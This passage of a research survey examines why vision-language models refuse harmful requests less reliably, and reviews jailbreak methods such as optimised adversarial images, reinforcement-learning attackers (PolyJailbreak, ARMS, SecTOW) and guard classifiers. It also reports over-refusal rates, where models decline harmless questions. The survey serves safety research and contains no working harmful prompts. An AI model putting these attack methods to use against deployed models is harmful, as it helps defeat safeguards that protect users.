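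Freezing the language model's weights preserves its refusals, and this doesn't require cross-attention. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a speech system that feeds audio directly into the token sequence while the language model stays frozen. With pictures, however, freezing limits performance. *NVLM* (2024) reports that freezing gives poor results when pictures enter through the token sequence. It worked reasonably well with cross-attention, but a frozen model with 72 billion parameters performed only about as well as a 34-billion-parameter one.

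Wang and colleagues did not compare Llama 3.2 Vision with Llama 3.1, so their claim about frozen models is based only on the design. A direct test would have been useful because Meta also tuned the vision model for helpfulness and safety, and the argument holds only if that tuning left the original weights unchanged.

### LLaVA and Vicuna without pictures

Wang and colleagues studied retraining by comparing the seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna, the language model it was built from. They gave each model 400 harmful instructions in text alone, in three settings. Two of the settings placed an invented dialogue before the instruction.

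| Earlier dialogue | LLaVA | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 36.5% |
| Harmless | 21.3% | 18.5% |
| Malicious | 38.8% | 31.5% |
| Average | 35.0% | 28.8% |

Without earlier dialogue, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 34 more instructions than Vicuna, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. After a harmless dialogue, the gap was only 11, which could easily be due to chance. Even a malicious dialogue made both models safer than no dialogue did, perhaps because it made the attack easier to detect.

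The size of the effect is uncertain. LLaVA's success rate without a picture is 45.0% in this comparison, 37.0% in a later experiment with pictures and 22.8% in the tests of the finished attack, probably because the judge or the settings differed. The 37.0% is almost the same as Vicuna's rate in the table, so a change in the experiment can matter as much as the retraining. LLaVA's input also contained a placeholder where the picture would normally go, and the model gave it considerable attention, which may explain some of the gap between the two models.

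Wang and colleagues also found that LLaVA put less attention weight than Vicuna on the words that made a request harmful, and they suggest that this is why LLaVA refused less often. But their attention plots show only one instruction, and attention weights don't prove what caused an answer. A better test would be to increase the attention on those words and check whether LLaVA refuses more often.

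Comparing one pair of models can show that adding vision sometimes weakens refusals, but not that it always does. It also can't show that the pictures cause the weakening, since further training on text alone can weaken refusals too. Telling these causes apart would require a version of Vicuna with a similar amount of extra training on text.

### Other pairs of models

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) had already tested the same pair, Vicuna and LLaVA, without pictures. They used XSTest, which measures both unsafe compliance and excessive refusal. Of its 200 unsafe questions, Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% and LLaVA 26.5%. LLaVA also answered 91% of the harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, compared with Vicuna's 74%, so retraining had made it more compliant in general.

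Zong and colleagues found harmful examples in LLaVA's training data and trained a new version without them. The new version still failed to refuse 22.5% of the unsafe questions. For the 13-billion-parameter pair, the rate rose from 5.5% to 10.0% with the original data but only to 6.5% with the cleaned data. Harmful training examples therefore explain some of the weakening in refusals, but how much depends on the model and the test.

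In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) report the best-controlled experiment. They filtered unsafe text and images out of LLaVA's training data and used the rest to add vision to Llama 2 Chat. The attack success rate on text-only tests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. That is a much larger increase than Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because Llama 2 Chat was so cautious to begin with. It refused 68% of XSTest's harmless questions before the training and about 20% afterwards.

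Attacks on the new model succeeded 96.2% of the time in tests with pictures. Those tests used different requests from the tests that gave 54.4%, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of the pictures. Further training on safety examples cut both rates to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73% of the harmless questions.

*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) compared three VLMs with the language models they were built on, labelling the answers by hand. Each VLM gave more harmful answers than its language model. However, the VLMs always received a picture, which was blank for text-only input, so the study can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of having a picture.

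Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *The VLLM Safety Paradox* that pictures, rather than retraining, weaken refusals. They plotted the internal vectors of three VLMs and their language models. Harmful and harmless instructions formed separate groups in the original language models and mostly stayed separate in the retrained ones, but they mixed together when a picture was present.

Guo and colleagues' plots are weak evidence for this. For inputs with pictures, they averaged the vectors of all the text and image tokens. Many of the pictures appeared with both a harmful and a harmless instruction, and a picture usually takes up many more tokens than a short instruction. The two averages would therefore be similar even if the model had clearly recognised the harmful request. A model can also tell the two kinds of request apart and still answer both. But Zong's and Lee's experiments measured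 the models' answers and found a loss of safety even without pictures, so retraining does seem to be part of the cause.

### How pictures blur harmful and harmless requests

Wang and colleagues measured the blurring in LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision. They paired each harmful instruction with a similar harmless one and recorded the vectors these produced inside each model. Their measure of separation is

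separation = distance between the two groups' centres / average distance within the groups

For example, if the centres are 0.2 apart and the average distance within the groups is 0.5, the separation is 0.4. The table gives the separation at the fifth-to-last layer and the attack success rate for the same kinds of input. The column headings in the paper's table of success rates don't line up with its numbers, so the rates here follow the paper's text.

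| Picture | LLaVA separation | LLaVA success | Llama separation | Llama success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 37.0% | 1.88 | 24.3% |
| Blank | 0.34 | 64.5% | 0.93 | 15.0% |
| Harmful, same topic | 0.34 | 74.5% | 0.92 | 11.8% |
| The request in writing | 0.29 | 76.5% | 0.80 | 3.5% |

LLaVA fits the explanation because its separation fell and the attack success rate rose with every kind of picture. Most of the increase came from having any picture, since a blank one added 27.5 points.

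Llama does not fit this pattern. A blank picture halved its separation, a much larger drop than LLaVA's 24%, although Wang and colleagues describe Llama's decline as the smaller one. Yet attacks on Llama succeeded less often with every kind of picture, so a drop in separation isn't enough on its own to weaken refusals. Llama's separation with pictures was still higher than LLaVA's without them, so it may not have fallen far enough to matter. Meta's safety tuning could also explain why Llama refused more often, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether freezing the language model protects it once a picture is present.

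Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that pictures make both models easier to attack, and they report that the success rate for Llama rises from 21.1% to 32.5%. The second figure is higher than the rate for any single kind of input, so they must have counted an instruction as a success if any version of it worked, and the increase comes from the extra attempts.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, used a better control by replacing each picture with a caption that had roughly the same meaning. They then trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal vectors. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the classifier was about 90% accurate with captions and 65% with pictures. A classifier trained on the captioned requests labelled as safe about 70% of the harmful requests that had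 pictures.

This suggests that pictures move harmful requests towards the region where the model represents harmless ones. Zou and colleagues measured the movement with two differences:

s = mean(harmless text) − mean(harmful text)

m = mean(harmful requests with pictures) − mean(the same requests with captions)

The cosine similarity between m and s is high when adding the picture moves a request in the harmless direction, and it was higher for attacks that succeeded. Removing this part of the movement made the models safer, which is stronger evidence than the correlation that the movement weakens refusals. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that a similar correction reduced LLaVA's share of unsafe answers to requests with pictures from 61.5% to as little as 3.2%.

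One objection is that a caption may state the harmful content more clearly than the picture shows it. *MMAligner* (2026) checked for this by having GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash judge whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. They agreed that at least 97% of the unsafe pairs matched. Four open models still refused the versions with pictures less often, with an average drop of 31.6%. But the check shows only that two strong models could interpret the pictures. LLaVA may have failed to interpret some of them, which would partly explain why it didn't refuse.

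### Newer models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten newer VLMs on 472 harmful requests. Adding a harmful picture to openly harmful text made little difference to how often most of them refused. The refusal rate fell from 91% to 77% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 79% to 68% in GLM-4.1V, but rose by ten points in Qwen3-VL-2B and five in Gemma 4. It changed by less than four points in the other six models. Li and colleagues chose requests that models consistently refuse in text, so the pictures might have made more difference with borderline requests.

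The models refused less often when the harm was only in the picture. Li and colleagues asked them to list the steps of the activity shown, with a text prompt that didn't describe it. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93%, compared with 62% to 100% when the picture instead contained the harmful request in writing. The models seem to recognise harm more reliably in words, even when the words are inside an image. This helps explain Arondight's high success rate with pictures of prohibited scenes and prompts free of toxic wording.

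The same study found a likely reason inside the models. Each model had 48 to 130 neurons that mattered for refusing harmful text, and disabling them cut refusals by 9 to 33 points on similar requests. The same search for neurons that respond to harmful pictures found at most nine per model, and disabling these had little consistent effect on new pictures. Refusals of harmful pictures seem to depend on a broader pattern of activity that is harder to locate. The gap also appeared in models released as natively multimodal, so adding vision to a finished language model can't fully explain it.

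Refusals of harmful text and harmful pictures do rely partly on the same mechanisms, though. Disabling the text neurons also reduced refusals when the text was neutral and the picture harmful. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) finds that directions linked to refusal in text also work for inputs with pictures. It warns that pictures can shift a model along these directions whether or not the request is safe, so strengthening the directions can make the model refuse harmless requests.

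A blank picture can also make a model refuse more often, the opposite of its effect in LLaVA. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank image to harmless questions on sensitive topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of them without the image and 63% with it. Refusals rose from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash. On harmful requests, the blank image lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 18 percentage points.

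The effect was absent in three open models and reversed in two. It was about 30 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, which Zhang and colleagues ran themselves without any outside filter, so it must come from the model itself. Telling the models to ignore the image reduced the effect only slightly. A blank image therefore isn't the neutral substitute for no image that Pantazopoulos and colleagues had assumed it was.

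Together, these studies suggest that results from LLaVA are poor predictors of how newer models behave. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) also finds that refusals are much easier to distinguish from answers inside Qwen3-VL than inside LLaVA-1.6. A picture may make one model treat a request as harmless and another treat it as suspicious. In all these studies, though, models recognise harmful requests less reliably when the harm is only in the picture.

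### The reinforcement-learning attack

The second half of *PolyJailbreak* uses these findings to build an attack trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning method. An actor network chooses how to change the text and picture, and two critic networks estimate the future reward of each choice. Training uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating the reward, and an entropy bonus encourages the actor to explore. The reward is R_safe + R_sim + R_style. R_safe rewards harmful answers and penalises refusals and extra steps, R_sim rewards similarity to a reference answer, and R_style rewards variety in the text and picture. The variety reward is fairly weak because its text part measures variety within a single text and its image part mainly compares the picture with the previous one. The actor could therefore repeat old prompts and still earn this reward. With up to 15 steps per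 instruction, PolyJailbreak succeeded 83.3% of the time on average across eight models, compared with 65.2% for the next best attack. Its success rate was 97.5% on GPT-4o but only 34.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Wang and colleagues also tested the attack's texts and pictures separately.

| Input | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 Vision | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 4.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 8.9% |
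| Original instruction, attack picture | 9.5% | 25.0% | 3.0% | 21.1% |
| Attack text alone | 71.0% | 25.5% | 53.4% | 58.6% |
| Attack text and picture | 97.5% | 97.3% | 75.9% | 83.3% |

On average, the text contributed more to the attacks' success than the picture did. Adding a picture to an openly harmful instruction helped little on GPT-4o and made Llama refuse more often, but adding one to the attack text helped on all three models in the table, especially Gemini. Some of the attack texts may not have made sense without their pictures, so the text-only success rates could understate how well text written to stand alone would work.

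### Pixel changes and misleading meanings

A picture can make a VLM fail because of what it shows or because of small patterns in its pixels. A meaning-level attack relies on content a person can understand, such as a scene that completes a harmful request. In a pixel-level attack, the attacker adjusts the pixel values until the model complies, and the changes may be too small for a person to notice.

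Pixel-level attacks attracted attention first. In 2023, Carlini et al. and Qi et al. showed that attackers with access to a VLM's weights could optimise images to make the model produce harmful text. Qi et al. found that a single image could make a model follow many harmful instructions.

These attacks use gradients. The attacker collects pairs of harmful prompts and answers, then changes the image v to minimise

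L(v) = −Σ log p(answer | prompt, v)

The sum covers all the pairs, and the loss L falls as the answers become more likely.

To work against a black-box target, such an image has to transfer from another model, which rarely happens. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open VLMs. Their optimised images always worked on the model they were made for, usually within 500 updates. They had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the original target. Images optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on the rest.

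Optimised images did transfer between near-identical models. When two models started from the same weights and differed only in some extra training data, an image optimised for one raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. More training made transfer harder. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data raised the score only from 30% to about 40% once the model had completed three passes.

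Optimising an image on eight very similar models brought the score on a ninth close to the maximum, except when the ninth had gone through a different sequence of training stages. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore offers less protection if the model is a lightly modified version of an open one, because an attacker can build other versions of the open model and optimise an image on those. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that wider transfer is impossible, only that they rarely achieved it despite considerable effort.

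Later work suggests that meaning-level attacks transfer better. Wang and colleagues report that PolyJailbreak inputs developed against Claude or Llama also worked on other models, and STARE's generated pictures increased toxic replies from models it had not trained against. This is plausible because different VLMs learn to recognise the same objects and scenes but don't necessarily respond to the same pixel pattern. However, when a picture and its prompt transfer together, that doesn't prove the picture was responsible, since the text may have had most of the effect.

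Zhang and colleagues' experiments also show that a picture can affect refusals even if it has no meaning or optimised pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of a set of questions when no image was included, 73% with a small blank image and 86% with a large one. Adding a similar amount of irrelevant text did not raise refusals above 54%, so the longer input does not explain the increase. Experiments on how a picture's meaning affects refusals should therefore keep image size the same and compare the picture with other pictures as well as with no picture.

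## ARMS: training models on the failures found

Most of the systems described so far find failures but don't use them to repair the target. In *ARMS* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues used an attacker with 17 strategies to build a dataset of 30,000 training cases, then fine-tuned a VLM on 2,000 of them. After this training, an earlier text-only attack succeeded 17.3% of the time, down from 82.7%. The ARMS attacker, which adapts its attacks, still succeeded 69.6% of the time, down from 98.5%.

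### How ARMS searches

The attacker is GPT-4o with 17 tools, each carrying out one strategy. It starts from a given harmful request or writes its own requests from a description of a type of risk. It picks a tool, sends the resulting text and picture to the target, and reads the judge's score and explanation. It can then apply a second strategy to the same test case or start again, for up to 30 steps. The search doesn't change any model's weights.

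ARMS stores past attacks in a grid with a row for each risk category and a column for each strategy. Each cell holds only the most harmful attack found so far for that pair, so a new attack can replace only one with the same risk category and strategy. This prevents one very successful strategy from displacing the others.

For each new request, ARMS either ignores the memory or looks up three stored attacks on similar requests. The probability that it ignores the memory on the i-th request is

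εᵢ = 0.1 + 0.9 · e^−(i−1)

The exploration rate is 100% for the first request, 43% for the second and 12% for the fifth, and then stays near 10%. Chen and colleagues describe the schedule as broad exploration that gives way to exploitation, but the change is nearly complete by the fifth request.

On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ARMS scored 95.2% with its memory, 89.4% when it retrieved no stored attacks and 86.0% when it always ignored the memory. The last two settings should be equivalent, so their gap suggests that chance can move the score by about three points. Having many strategies mattered more than the memory, since applying every strategy to each request and keeping the best result already scored 84.0%, well above the 72.1% of X-Teaming, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison.

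### The 30,000 cases

The cases come from successful attacks on GPT-4o and two Claude models. Chen and colleagues took equal numbers from each risk category, then grouped the cases in each category by meaning and sampled evenly across the groups. Of the 51 categories, 12 cover general risks, 13 come from the EU AI Act, 10 come from a standard list of software security flaws, and 16 come from a report by FINRA, a US financial regulator.

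The dataset covers many subjects, but its strategies were not balanced in the same way. Four of the 17 account for 67% of the cases, while the three rarest have 62 cases between them.

To turn the attacks into training data, the researchers had another VLM replace each harmful answer with a refusal explaining which policy the request violates. They also used a technique meant to make refusals depend on more than the first few words of an answer.

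### Fine-tuning InternVL3

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of InternVL3-38B, an open VLM. They trained one on only harmless examples, and each of the other two on 4,000 harmless examples and 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples came from ARMS for one of these two versions and from the existing benchmark JailbreakV for the other.

They tested each version with three attacks. X-Teaming uses only text and adapts over a conversation, while SI-Attack rearranges the text and picture of an existing attack. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers to the 60 requests from the StrongReject benchmark. For the 65 requests based on the EU AI Act, it gives the share of answers that received the highest of five harm ratings.

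| Safety data | ARMS, StrongReject | X-Teaming, StrongReject | SI-Attack, StrongReject | ARMS, EU | X-Teaming, EU | SI-Attack, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 98.5% | 82.7% | 67.7% | 87.7% | 50.8% | 67.7% |
| None, harmless only | 95.0% | 80.8% | 66.5% | 89.2% | 53.8% | 70.8% |
| JailbreakV | 98.0% | 86.5% | 20.6% | 87.7% | 56.9% | 16.9% |
| ARMS | 69.6% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

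Training on JailbreakV made the model much better at resisting SI-Attack but no better at resisting the other two attacks. A developer who had tested only with SI-Attack would have thought the model far safer than it was.

The ARMS data helped against all three. The result for SI-Attack is the least informative, because it is one of ARMS's 17 strategies and the training data contains examples of it. X-Teaming is a different attacker, so the drop from 82.7% to 17.3% is the best evidence in the table that the training generalised.

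ARMS writes new attacks for each target, so its results presumably come from fresh runs against the fine-tuned models, though Chen and colleagues don't say so explicitly. If so, the remaining 69.6% is what a persistent attacker could still achieve after fine-tuning. The drop may be larger on the EU requests partly because the training data covers the same categories. The scoring also differs, because an answer that becomes only slightly less harmful counts as a complete success for the defence on the EU requests but not on StrongReject.

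After fine-tuning, InternVL3 resisted ARMS better than any of the commercial models in the study. ARMS's lowest scores against those models were 79.8% on StrongReject and 72.3% on the EU requests, both for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. InternVL3 had probably learned to recognise ARMS's methods, which the commercial models had never trained on. Its 6,000 training examples are unlikely to have made it safer than Claude in general.

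The comparison with JailbreakV also doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The JailbreakV examples came with standard refusals, while the ARMS examples had explanations and the extra technique for stronger refusals. Either could account for some of the gap. A cleaner experiment would use the same kind of refusal for both datasets, or compare training on ARMS cases from three strategies with training on the same number of cases from all 17.

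Ordinary abilities changed little. MMMU and MMMU-Pro test college-level questions with pictures, and MathVista tests visual mathematics.

| Safety data | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.8% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| None, harmless only | 64.9% | 42.9% | 72.6% |
| JailbreakV | 60.0% | 39.7% | 69.0% |
| ARMS | 64.5% | 40.5% | 71.7% |

The fairest comparison is with the version trained only on harmless examples. Adding the ARMS data lowered that version's scores by 0.4 points on MMMU, 2.4 on MMMU-Pro and 0.9 on MathVista. The fine-tuning results don't include how often the model refused harmless requests.

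### Old attacks and new ones

A model can learn to refuse its training examples for the wrong reason. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on VLGuard, a widely used safety dataset. The model refused nearly all of VLGuard's unsafe requests. When the researchers reworded the requests to begin with a common question word, 29% succeeded at the first attempt and more than half within three. Rewordings without that word remained ineffective, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the result.

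This happened because more than 80% of the safe questions in the training data, VLGuard, began with that word, so the model had learned to associate it with answering. The paired data in ContraSafe-VL should prevent this particular shortcut, because each text appears in both a safe and an unsafe pair.

Similar problems occur in text models. *AutoRed* (2025) attributes a large safety gain after fine-tuning to the test prompts having the same style as the training prompts. The obvious remedy is to run the attacker again after fine-tuning. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) did this for three families of text models. Attack success fell by 17 to 83 percentage points on Qwen and by 24 to 66 on Granite. On Llama it fell by at most 3 points, although the attacker needed two to four times as many queries there.

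Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, trained VLMs to examine the request, the picture and the two together before answering. They then ran IDEATOR against the trained models and found that it succeeded less often and needed more queries. This is the right kind of test, but IDEATOR's attacker was MiniGPT-4, which is weak by current standards.

ARMS's results on Claude Sonnet 4 show that a fixed test can greatly understate how often a model fails. Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers to 48.5% of the EU cases in a benchmark of pre-made ARMS attacks, none of which were developed against it. When ARMS attacked the model directly, the rate on EU requests was 75.4%. The two sets of requests were not identical, but the gap was even larger in the security and financial categories.

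### Training in alternating rounds

Researchers can keep updating the attacker and the defender in turn, rather than repairing a model once. *Safin-1.5* (2026) gives a good reason to collect new attacks each time: earlier updates may themselves have introduced weaknesses.

*Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO to train two copies of Qwen2-VL-7B, one as an attacker and one as a defender. The attacker writes new texts for existing pictures and earns a reward when the defender gives a harmful answer. The researchers keep the texts that succeed in at least half of repeated attempts and add an equal number of harmless examples. The defender then earns a reward for refusing the attacks and answering the harmless examples.

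| Measure | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, JailBreakV-28k | 19.2% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Attacks, FigStep | 33.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Attacks, MM-SafetyBench | 67.3% | 14.0% | 5.2% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Harmless questions refused, MMMU | 0.0% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The later rounds also used new data, so they don't show whether alternating helps more than training once on the same total amount of data.

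SecTOW provides the most direct evidence that a more varied attacker trains a stronger defender. Dai and colleagues normally stop training the attacker when the variety of its texts falls by 10%. Without this monitoring, the attacker earned high rewards but produced more repetitive texts. Attacks on the final defender then succeeded 37.4% of the time on MM-SafetyBench instead of 3.0%, and 9.1% of the time on JailBreakV-28k instead of 0.6%. The measure of variety only compares wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attacker had lost whole strategies or just ways of phrasing them.

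Dai and colleagues tested the final defender only on fixed benchmarks. The attacker improved each round and eventually succeeded 55.1% of the time, but this rate was measured against the original Qwen2-VL. They could have learned much more about robustness by training a new attacker against the final defender.

*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach without training the attacker. A language model rewrites and combines successful texts, the defender trains on everything found so far, and the search starts again against the updated defender. On held-out attacks, the success rate against Qwen3-VL-8B was 20.9% before training, 7.7% after fine-tuning on a fixed dataset and 2.5% after three alternating rounds. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had about 80 cases, so the two kinds of training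 would differ by only four answers. LLaVA-1.5 still failed on 34.2% of one held-out set after alternating training, compared with 39.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Neither system changes the images. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does, by alternating training between a VLM and an attacker that edits images, but it is meant to correct mistakes in perception rather than prevent harmful answers. A safety version could use RedDiffuser's or STARE's image generator as the attacker.

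Later rounds bring smaller gains. In the text-only system *CHASE* (2026), the average harm score on held-out attacks was 0.272 after one round, 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three. Alternating also doesn't guarantee variety, since training the target only delayed the narrowing of Tava's attacks.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a lower rate means little without a measure of excess refusal. SecTOW's results show that a test of ordinary ability can miss this problem. Plain fine-tuning made the model refuse 20.6% of MMMU's harmless questions, but its accuracy on MMMU fell only from 54.1% to 52.7%. ARMS's nearly unchanged MMMU score therefore can't rule out a large rise in refusals, especially for harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which MMMU hardly tests.

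The same shortcuts that let attacks succeed can cause these refusals. Chen, Yao and colleagues found that another opening word appeared only in VLGuard's unsafe requests, and that adding it to a harmless request often made the model refuse. They propose unlearning, which trains a model to lose harmful knowledge instead of teaching it which requests to refuse. Unlearning lowered attack success by up to 60% and unnecessary refusals by more than 84%.

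Other researchers build helpfulness into the training. SecTOW rewards the defender for answering harmless requests, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) does the same for text models to stop them from refusing everything. When Dai and colleagues removed the rule that stops training once refusals of harmless requests reach 5%, the refusal rate on MMMU rose from 0.8% to 13.3%, but safety barely improved.

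Warnings added to the prompt can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. When Shi and colleagues tested AdaShield on Qwen3-VL-8B, it cut the success rate of held-out attacks from 20.9% to 2.5% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.5% to 20%. Alternating training achieved the same attack success rate with no refusals of harmless requests, though the harmless set seems to have had only about 40 requests.

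### Classifiers around the model

Developers can also use separate classifiers alongside a model. An input classifier checks the text and picture before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Output classifiers seem particularly useful for VLMs because models recognise harm less reliably in pictures than in words, and a harmful answer is in words even when the request was in a picture.

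Suppose 20% of attacks get past a model's refusals and a classifier misses 10% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, 2% of attacks succeed. If the classifier misses the same attacks that get past the model, as many as 10% succeed. An attacker who gets feedback from both will look for attacks that get past both. The classifier's false alarms also add to the model's own unnecessary refusals.

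External image filters did not stop RedDiffuser's attacks, and Cui and colleagues found that MAMJ remained effective against two external guard models. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models equipped with several defences, reports a success rate of 52.8% on commercial VLMs.

Google tested a combination of this kind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. To succeed, an attack had to get past both the monitor and the model's own refusals. The attacker learned after each attempt which of the two had stopped it, but repeating the first step worked better than revising the attack. Automatically improving the attacker's instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. The tests used short-context attacks. The results don't give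 a separate success rate for images, so they don't show whether the combination protects against images as well as against text.

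## What the cases share and whether their numbers can be compared

The main systems for attacking VLMs all repeat a loop of proposing, querying, scoring and revising, and none needs the target's weights. They differ in what they revise in response to the score and in how the researchers count successes, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

| System | What the score changes | Image generator | Reward or feedback | Source of variety | Judge | Queries |
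|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arondight | Prompt writer's weights | GPT-4's image function, black-box | Harm, novelty, match with picture | Entropy bonus, novelty rewards | Two classifiers and people | Ten answers per query |
| RedDiffuser | Generator's weights | Own copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Toxicity, match with description | A different sentence for each picture | Two classifiers | About 86,000 pictures in training |
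| STARE | Weights of text editor and generator | Own copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Toxicity, match with text | Random noise in the edits | Two classifiers | 32 pictures per sentence in training |
| IDEATOR | The next test case | Stable Diffusion 3, unchanged | Target's answers | Fresh starts | People | Up to 21 test cases per goal |
| MAMJ | Instructions, then attacker's weights | Z-Image, unchanged | Harm score | Archive of instructions | GPT-4o | About 8,800 attempts in training, then two rounds per question |
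| TreeTeaming | Tree of strategies | Unchanged, with editing tools | Success rates, reasons for failure | Instruction to add what the tree lacks | Llama Guard 3 | Up to five tries for each of 15 strategies |
| ARMS | Memory of past attacks | Unchanged, among its tools | Harm score with explanation | 17 strategies, memory sorted by risk and strategy | Automatic, graded | Up to 30 steps per request |

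The part of a method that the score changes also determines what a developer has at the end. TreeTeaming produces a list of strategies and ARMS produces a grid of past attacks, both of which people can read and sort. A trained attacker or generator stores what it has learned in its weights, so the developer has to run it and look for patterns in the output. IDEATOR keeps nothing after it stops working on a goal.

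RedDiffuser and STARE need more access than the others because they train the image generator. Mao and colleagues describe STARE as the only method that uses reinforcement learning to update a generator's velocity field while treating the VLM as a black box. This is true only in the narrow sense that RedDiffuser's older generator predicts noise instead of a velocity. The two methods train their generators in much the same way. Mao and colleagues did not run RedDiffuser as a baseline, so the closest comparison is with their single-level version of STARE, which uses a training method similar to RedDiffuser's.

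RedDiffuser and STARE also test for a different failure. They count an attack as successful when the model continues a sentence offensively, whereas MAMJ and TreeTeaming count one when the model answers a harmful request. No correction can therefore make STARE's 31.4% on LLaVA comparable to MAMJ's 82.0% on GPT-4o.

### One attack with four success rates

FigStep is a fixed attack that doesn't adapt to the target, so it is a simple way to check whether rates from different papers are comparable. Three of the papers used it as a baseline against a GPT-4 model.

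| Paper | Target | Questions | Judge | Answers per question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arondight | GPT-4 | 1,400 in 14 scenarios | Two classifiers and people | 10 | 24.4% |
| TreeTeaming | GPT-4o | 500 in 10 categories | Llama Guard 3 | 5 | 3.4% |
| MAMJ | GPT-4o | 1,680 in 13 scenarios | GPT-4o | 1 | 14.4% |
| MAMJ | GPT-4o | 500 in 10 categories | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.0% |

Both sets of 500 questions are called SafeBench, but they come from different papers. The MAMJ paper also prints GPT-4o's 14.4% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The figure is probably correct for GPT-4o, because Cui and colleagues had a second judge rescore GPT-4o's answers and got 14.5%, with slightly different numbers in most scenarios.

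The choice of scenarios does not explain the gap in FigStep's success rate between Arondight and MAMJ. On the 12 scenarios they share, FigStep averages 28.4% in Arondight and 14.9% in MAMJ, so the gap grows from 10 points to 13.5. The gap also varies by scenario. FigStep succeeded 34% of the time on political lobbying in both papers, but on government decisions it succeeded 48% of the time in one and 5% in the other.

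Liu and colleagues kept only the worst of ten answers, which could explain the whole gap between their 24.4% and MAMJ's 14.4%. Their figure is compatible with a single-answer rate anywhere from 2.8% to 24.4%. The published figures therefore don't show whether GPT-4 or GPT-4o resisted FigStep better.

The gap between TreeTeaming and MAMJ is harder to explain, since both name GPT-4o as the target. TreeTeaming counted a test case as a success if any of five answers was harmful, which should have made its rate higher than MAMJ's, but it was lower. Differences in topic explain a little of the gap. TreeTeaming's ten categories all appear in MAMJ's larger set, and weighting those ten equally lowers MAMJ's figure from 14.4% to 11.9%. That leaves 8.5 points to be explained by differences in the wording of the questions, how each team made the pictures, the version of GPT-4o and the judge.

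TreeTeaming and MAMJ also report different success rates for two other fixed attacks, HADES and the one that comes with MM-SafetyBench. HADES succeeded 1.3% of the time in TreeTeaming and 12.8% in MAMJ, while the MM-SafetyBench attack succeeded 4.9% of the time in TreeTeaming and 10.1% in MAMJ. Of these two attacks and FigStep, the MM-SafetyBench attack was the strongest in TreeTeaming and the weakest in MAMJ.

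The judge is a likely cause of the difference. Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier from Meta, and Cui and colleagues used its successor, Llama Guard 4, as a filter in a test of defences. On 54% of the questions, MAMJ drew an answer that the GPT-4o judge scored as harmful and Llama Guard 4 let through. Cui and colleagues present this as a weakness of the filter, but a researcher who used Llama Guard 4 as the judge would also have counted all those answers as failed attacks.

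However, Li and colleagues got nearly the same success rate for TreeTeaming on GPT-4o when they replaced Llama Guard 3 with another judge. This may be because an attack that gets dozens of tries needs only one answer that the judge labels harmful, so two judges can give similar success rates even if they label many individual answers differently. Scoring one set of FigStep answers with both papers' judges would settle the question with little work.

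### Toxic continuations from 5% to 71%

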